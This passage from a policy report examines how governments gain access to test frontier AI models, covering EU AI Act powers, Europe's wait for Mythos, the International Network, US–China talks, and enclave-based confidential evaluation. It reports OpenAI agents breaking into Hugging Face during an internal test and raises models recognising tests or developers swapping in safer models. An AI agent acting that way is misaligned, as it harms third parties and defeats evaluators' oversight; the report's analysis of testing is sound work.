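A tester who needs more access than a developer offers must either compel the developer to provide it or negotiate an agreement. The European Union has the strongest power to compel access. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many kinds of task) and test it, even if the developer is American or Chinese. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to penalise developers that refuse.

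### Which models the EU can test

The AI Act applies to any developer, wherever it is based, that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, whether by selling access through an API or by offering the weights for download. Alibaba sells access to its models from servers in Frankfurt, so it would struggle to argue that the Act doesn't cover those models.

Developers have more duties if a model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in China's draft export controls. The largest Chinese model had passed the Act's threshold by October, according to Epoch AI's estimates. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 would pass it after training on about 17.5 trillion tokens. The European Commission can also change the threshold or designate a smaller model because of its abilities, its number of users or its access to tools. A modestly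 sized Chinese model that was unusually good at hacking could therefore qualify.

In the EU, developers of models with systemic risk must address dangers including chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyber attacks and loss of control, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). China's chatbot standard has no specific tests for any of these.

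The Act treats open-weight models more leniently only if they fall below the systemic-risk level and have a free and open-source licence.

| | Closed model | Free and open-source model |
|---|---|---|
| No systemic risk | Technical documents for regulators and for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy, a public summary of the training data | A copyright policy and a public summary of the training data |
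| Systemic risk | All of the above, plus safety testing, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | The same as for a closed model |

The exemption covers paperwork. The article that gives the Commission its power to test models makes no exception for open weights.

### What the Commission can demand

The European Commission's *Article 92* page sets out when its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, can evaluate one. The office can do so to check whether the developer is complying with the EU AI Act, if the information it has already requested isn't enough. If the model poses systemic risk, the office can also investigate that risk directly, especially after a warning from the Act's panel of scientific experts. Before demanding access, it can ask the developer about its internal tests and safeguards.

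Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted on 20 July 2026, the European Commission can ask for a model's weights, its source code, access to the servers that run it, and every level of access that the developer gives its own staff. The developer must not impose constraints that would materially impede the evaluation, which probably rules out tight limits on the number of requests.

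The Commission can also order a developer to switch off any logging that would record the tests. Otherwise the developer can keep the test questions, which is one of the main drawbacks of testing on a rival's servers. But a tester in Brussels can't see whether a company in Hangzhou has stopped logging, so the Commission would have to inspect the servers or trust the company.

These powers are useful even for models that anyone can download. For example, the Commission could test DeepSeek's filters or compare the published weights with the model that DeepSeek's own customers use. The AI Office can separately request documents about training data, which the regulation doesn't mention.

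The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. When judging their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. This precaution is sensible but could exclude some of the most experienced evaluators, since developers often hire them.

The EU's power under the Act is a doubtful basis for testing a model before its release. Zhang Ying (2026), in *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野*, a Chinese legal commentary, points out that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. Zhang argues that it is open to dispute whether the Act's duties apply to such models at all. This question matters for cases like that of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, which were running in an internal test.

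### If a developer refuses

If a developer withholds access, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In urgent cases where there is a risk of serious damage, the Commission can also keep a model off the EU market if it finds initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act.

This is a serious threat to a company that sells to European customers. It is weaker against a Chinese developer that has no staff or assets in Europe and gives away its model weights. The Commission could order the developer to stop offering the model, but it could not recall copies that people had already downloaded.

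A Chinese developer might also be unable to comply without breaking Chinese law. Article 36 of China's Data Security Law restricts giving data to foreign law-enforcement bodies, and it is more likely to cover the AI Office than CAISI because the AI Office can fine companies. The draft export controls would also require a licence to export the weights of a restricted model. Providing an API with the filters and logging turned off would avoid that requirement, but the Commission would then have to decide whether it could do without the weights.

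### The information requests of August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, about three weeks after it gained its enforcement powers. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that developers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their duties. (He is a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in dealings with the office.)

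Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests from the Commission. One set covered safety and security, including independent evaluations and how developers monitor their models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the EU's AI Office.

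Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, confirmed the requests to Euractiv but did not name the companies (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Zhang writes that the companies included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and that the developers of the most advanced models came from different regions. Chinese companies may therefore have received requests, but nobody outside the process can confirm this.

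A request for documents falls far short of a test, but the answers could show how a developer watches for misuse, which testers can't learn from downloaded weights or an ordinary user account. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can move on to an evaluation. Reports of its work up to early December describe only the requests.

The public may not learn much from an evaluation either, because the Commission has to protect business secrets and the experts it appoints must keep what they see confidential. CAISI published its scores for GLM-5.2 because it needed nothing from Z.ai and had no duty of confidentiality to the company.

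### Europe's wait for Mythos

Europe also had trouble getting access to American models in 2026. In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a group of mostly American companies and to about 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. Britain's AISI had tested the model before its release. As of 1 June, AISI was the only body outside the United States known to have had access, according to Mediafax's *Anthropic oferă UE acces la Mythos*.

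On 11 May, OpenAI said it would give European partners access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, while four or five meetings between the European Commission and Anthropic had produced no agreement, according to Antena 3's *Comisia Europeană cere acces la Inteligenţa Artificială avansată*. Anthropic told the Commission that it needed the US government's permission to share Mythos, according to Mint's *Anthropic grants EU access to Mythos*. The US government at first opposed sharing the model with other governments, to keep America's technological lead, according to StartupCafe's *Anthropic va oferi Uniunii Europene acces la modelul avansat de inteligenţă artificială*.

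By the start of June, Anthropic had offered the model to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, but the two sides had not settled the terms. One issue was how much access Anthropic would have to European systems while the agency used the model. Testers who use a Chinese company's servers also worry about what the developer can see.

A US order restricted Anthropic's best models to Americans. Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026) reported the European Commission's objection on 14 June. Two days later, Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2, which any European agency could download without permission.

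ENISA got access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 in September, three months after the company had released it to selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). The agency was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l'UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

The Commission's enforcement powers had taken effect five weeks earlier and may have given Anthropic another reason to agree. But BDM attributes the access to months of talks, and the power to demand a model belongs to the Commission, not ENISA. It is also unclear whether offering Mythos to a small, mostly American group placed it on the EU market. If it didn't, the Commission had no clear right to demand the model.

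The US government can therefore obstruct a European test much as China's could. An EU fine gives Anthropic a reason to cooperate, but Anthropic can't legally export a model if its own government forbids it. The White House's later request that OpenAI and Anthropic withhold new models from AISI showed that even a close ally with a long record of testing could lose access.

### The International Network

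Governments have formed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science to test AI together. It began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and changed its name in December 2025, when Britain became its coordinator, according to DSIT's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members, which do not include China: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States.

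The network has run three joint tests, mainly to find out how to make results from different countries comparable:

- **November 2024:** Members tested one model with two sets of evaluation software and recorded their settings, so that they could see how differences in method affected the scores. Singapore AISI's *A pilot testing exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* describes this pilot.
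- **February 2025:** Singapore, Japan and Britain led a test of how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).
- **July 2025:** Members tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber risks, according to the same department's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cyber tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

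The published lists of participants in the February and July 2025 tests include nine of the network's ten members. The United States is missing from both, although its institute, CAISI, has published more tests of Chinese models than any other government institute.

These exercises are directly relevant to Chinese models, whose scores have varied with the language and wording of the prompt. Two institutes that tested the same weights but prompted them differently could easily publish conflicting results.

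In July 2026, the network met in Seoul and completed its first guidance for outside evaluators. The guidance covers how to choose benchmarks, keep evaluations comparable, bring out a model's full ability and record the results. In a separate article, Canada's institute recommends that evaluators explain the purpose and methods of a test but withhold dangerous material, such as questions about weapons or details of successful jailbreaks. By that standard, CAISI could keep the PortBench tasks secret but should publish the full description it promised in May.

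Joining the network doesn't give an institute access to any developer's models, because the network has no power over developers. A shared testing method still helps when several members have access to the same model, as they do with open weights. Chinese institutes can also follow the published guidance without joining, which would make their results easier to compare with Western ones.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

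Trump and Xi agreed to a regular dialogue on AI at their Washington summit in September 2026. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. The two sides will "exchange views on risks and benefits" and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The quoted passages don't mention testing, access to models or sharing results.

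Neither the American nor the Chinese government has explained which AI incidents would justify using their communication channel or what information they would have to share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). The channel could still be useful if agents from a Chinese laboratory broke into an American company, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. American officials could ask Beijing whether the attack was deliberate, though they would have no way of checking the answer.

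Trump ruled out closer cooperation almost immediately, arguing that a country in the lead has no reason to share. "I'm not looking to open it up," he told reporters, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at a year or more, possibly two, while CAISI's estimates of the lead over Chinese models in 2026 ranged from four to eight months.

Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for coordination to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Euronews reported that Trump rejected global regulation of AI (*Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). BigGo Finance reported that the two leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails", but didn't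 explain what these were (*US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). This claim needs confirmation from a stronger source.

The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two presidents had reached a more specific agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Testing a model could not show whether either side was keeping to this agreement, because it concerns how armed forces use AI.

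It is unclear whether the dialogue met in November, as both governments had planned. The dialogue would be a natural place to propose a joint test. American and Chinese institutes could start small by running the same public benchmark on the same open-weight model and comparing scores, since neither side would have to reveal secrets.

### Testing a secret model with secret questions

A joint test of closed models is much harder. Suppose CAISI wanted to run HijackEval on a closed Qwen model. Alibaba would not hand over the weights, and CAISI would not send Alibaba its questions, because each must keep its material secret from the other.

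In March 2026, CAISI signed an agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for computing on data its owners want to keep private. According to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), the two will study how to evaluate AI when the data, the model or the benchmark has to stay confidential. NIST mentions national security as one reason for confidentiality, but its examples of what to measure include effects on productivity, and it doesn't mention foreign models.

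The partners plan to use OpenMined's PySyft software, which lets researchers analyse private information without seeing or copying it, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST’s CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined to Develop Privacy-Preserving Methods for AI Evaluations*. Usually, a researcher sends code to the owner of the data, who checks it, runs it and returns the result. This protects the owner but not the researcher, so if Alibaba ran CAISI's test this way on its own computers, it could read the questions.

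One solution is a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer whose memory is encrypted so that even the computer's owner can't read it. NIST's announcement doesn't specify a design, but a test of the Qwen model in an enclave could work like this:

1. CAISI and Alibaba agree on a program that will load the model, ask the questions, mark the answers and release only a total score. Both read the code and calculate its hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the code.
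2. They start the program in an enclave. The computer's chip calculates the hash of the program it is running and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in.
3. Each side checks the signature and compares the hash with its own. This tells them that the enclave is running the agreed program.
4. Alibaba encrypts the weights so that only the enclave can unlock them, and CAISI does the same with its questions.
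5. The program runs the test inside the enclave. It reports, for example, that attackers hijacked the model in 140 of 1,000 attempts, and gives a hash of the weights it tested.
6. The program deletes the weights and the questions.

The score reveals almost nothing about the weights. A whole number from 0 to 1,000 contains at most about 10 bits of information (log₂ 1,001), while the weights of Kimi K3 take up about 11 trillion bits even when compressed. CAISI could not reconstruct a model that large from any realistic number of scores.

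The hash of the weights would also help show whether the developer had changed the model after pre-release testing. If Alibaba later published the weights, anyone could calculate their hash and check that CAISI had tested the same model. This wouldn't work for a model that stayed closed, unless Alibaba also ran its public service in enclaves that customers could check.

Both sides would still have to trust the chip's manufacturer. The leading makers of chips with secure enclaves are American companies, so Alibaba would have to believe that the US government could not obtain the companies' keys. Researchers have also extracted secrets from enclaves by attaching equipment to a computer's memory, and whoever houses the machine is best placed to do this.

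CAISI would have to trust that Alibaba had supplied the model its customers use, and not a safer one prepared for the test. It would also have to accept a score without reading the answers, so it could not see whether the model had recognised that it was being tested, or whether a wrong setting had produced hundreds of empty replies. Alibaba could let CAISI read the answers, but a competitor would want detailed answers for training its own model. A sample of 50 might be enough to find obvious faults while giving a competitor little to train on.

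Practical problems grow with the size of the model. Kimi K3's compressed weights would fill at least 18 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and the enclave would have to protect all the chips and the connections between them. A cyber test would also need a simulated network inside the enclave. Testers usually adjust their prompts after seeing how a model responds, which is difficult if both sides have to approve each new version of the program. The method is therefore best suited to fixed sets of questions with answers that software can mark.

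NIST's announcement describes the software and the aims of the work with OpenMined, but reports no results. Until someone runs such a test on a large model, it is hard to know how much the encryption would slow the test down or whether a developer's lawyers would accept it.

The two sides would also have to agree on where to put the computer. If it were in Beijing, Alibaba would not need an export licence, but Chinese officials could open the machine holding CAISI's questions. Neither government would control a machine in Singapore, but Alibaba would have to send its weights abroad, and the draft export controls make no exception for encrypted weights.
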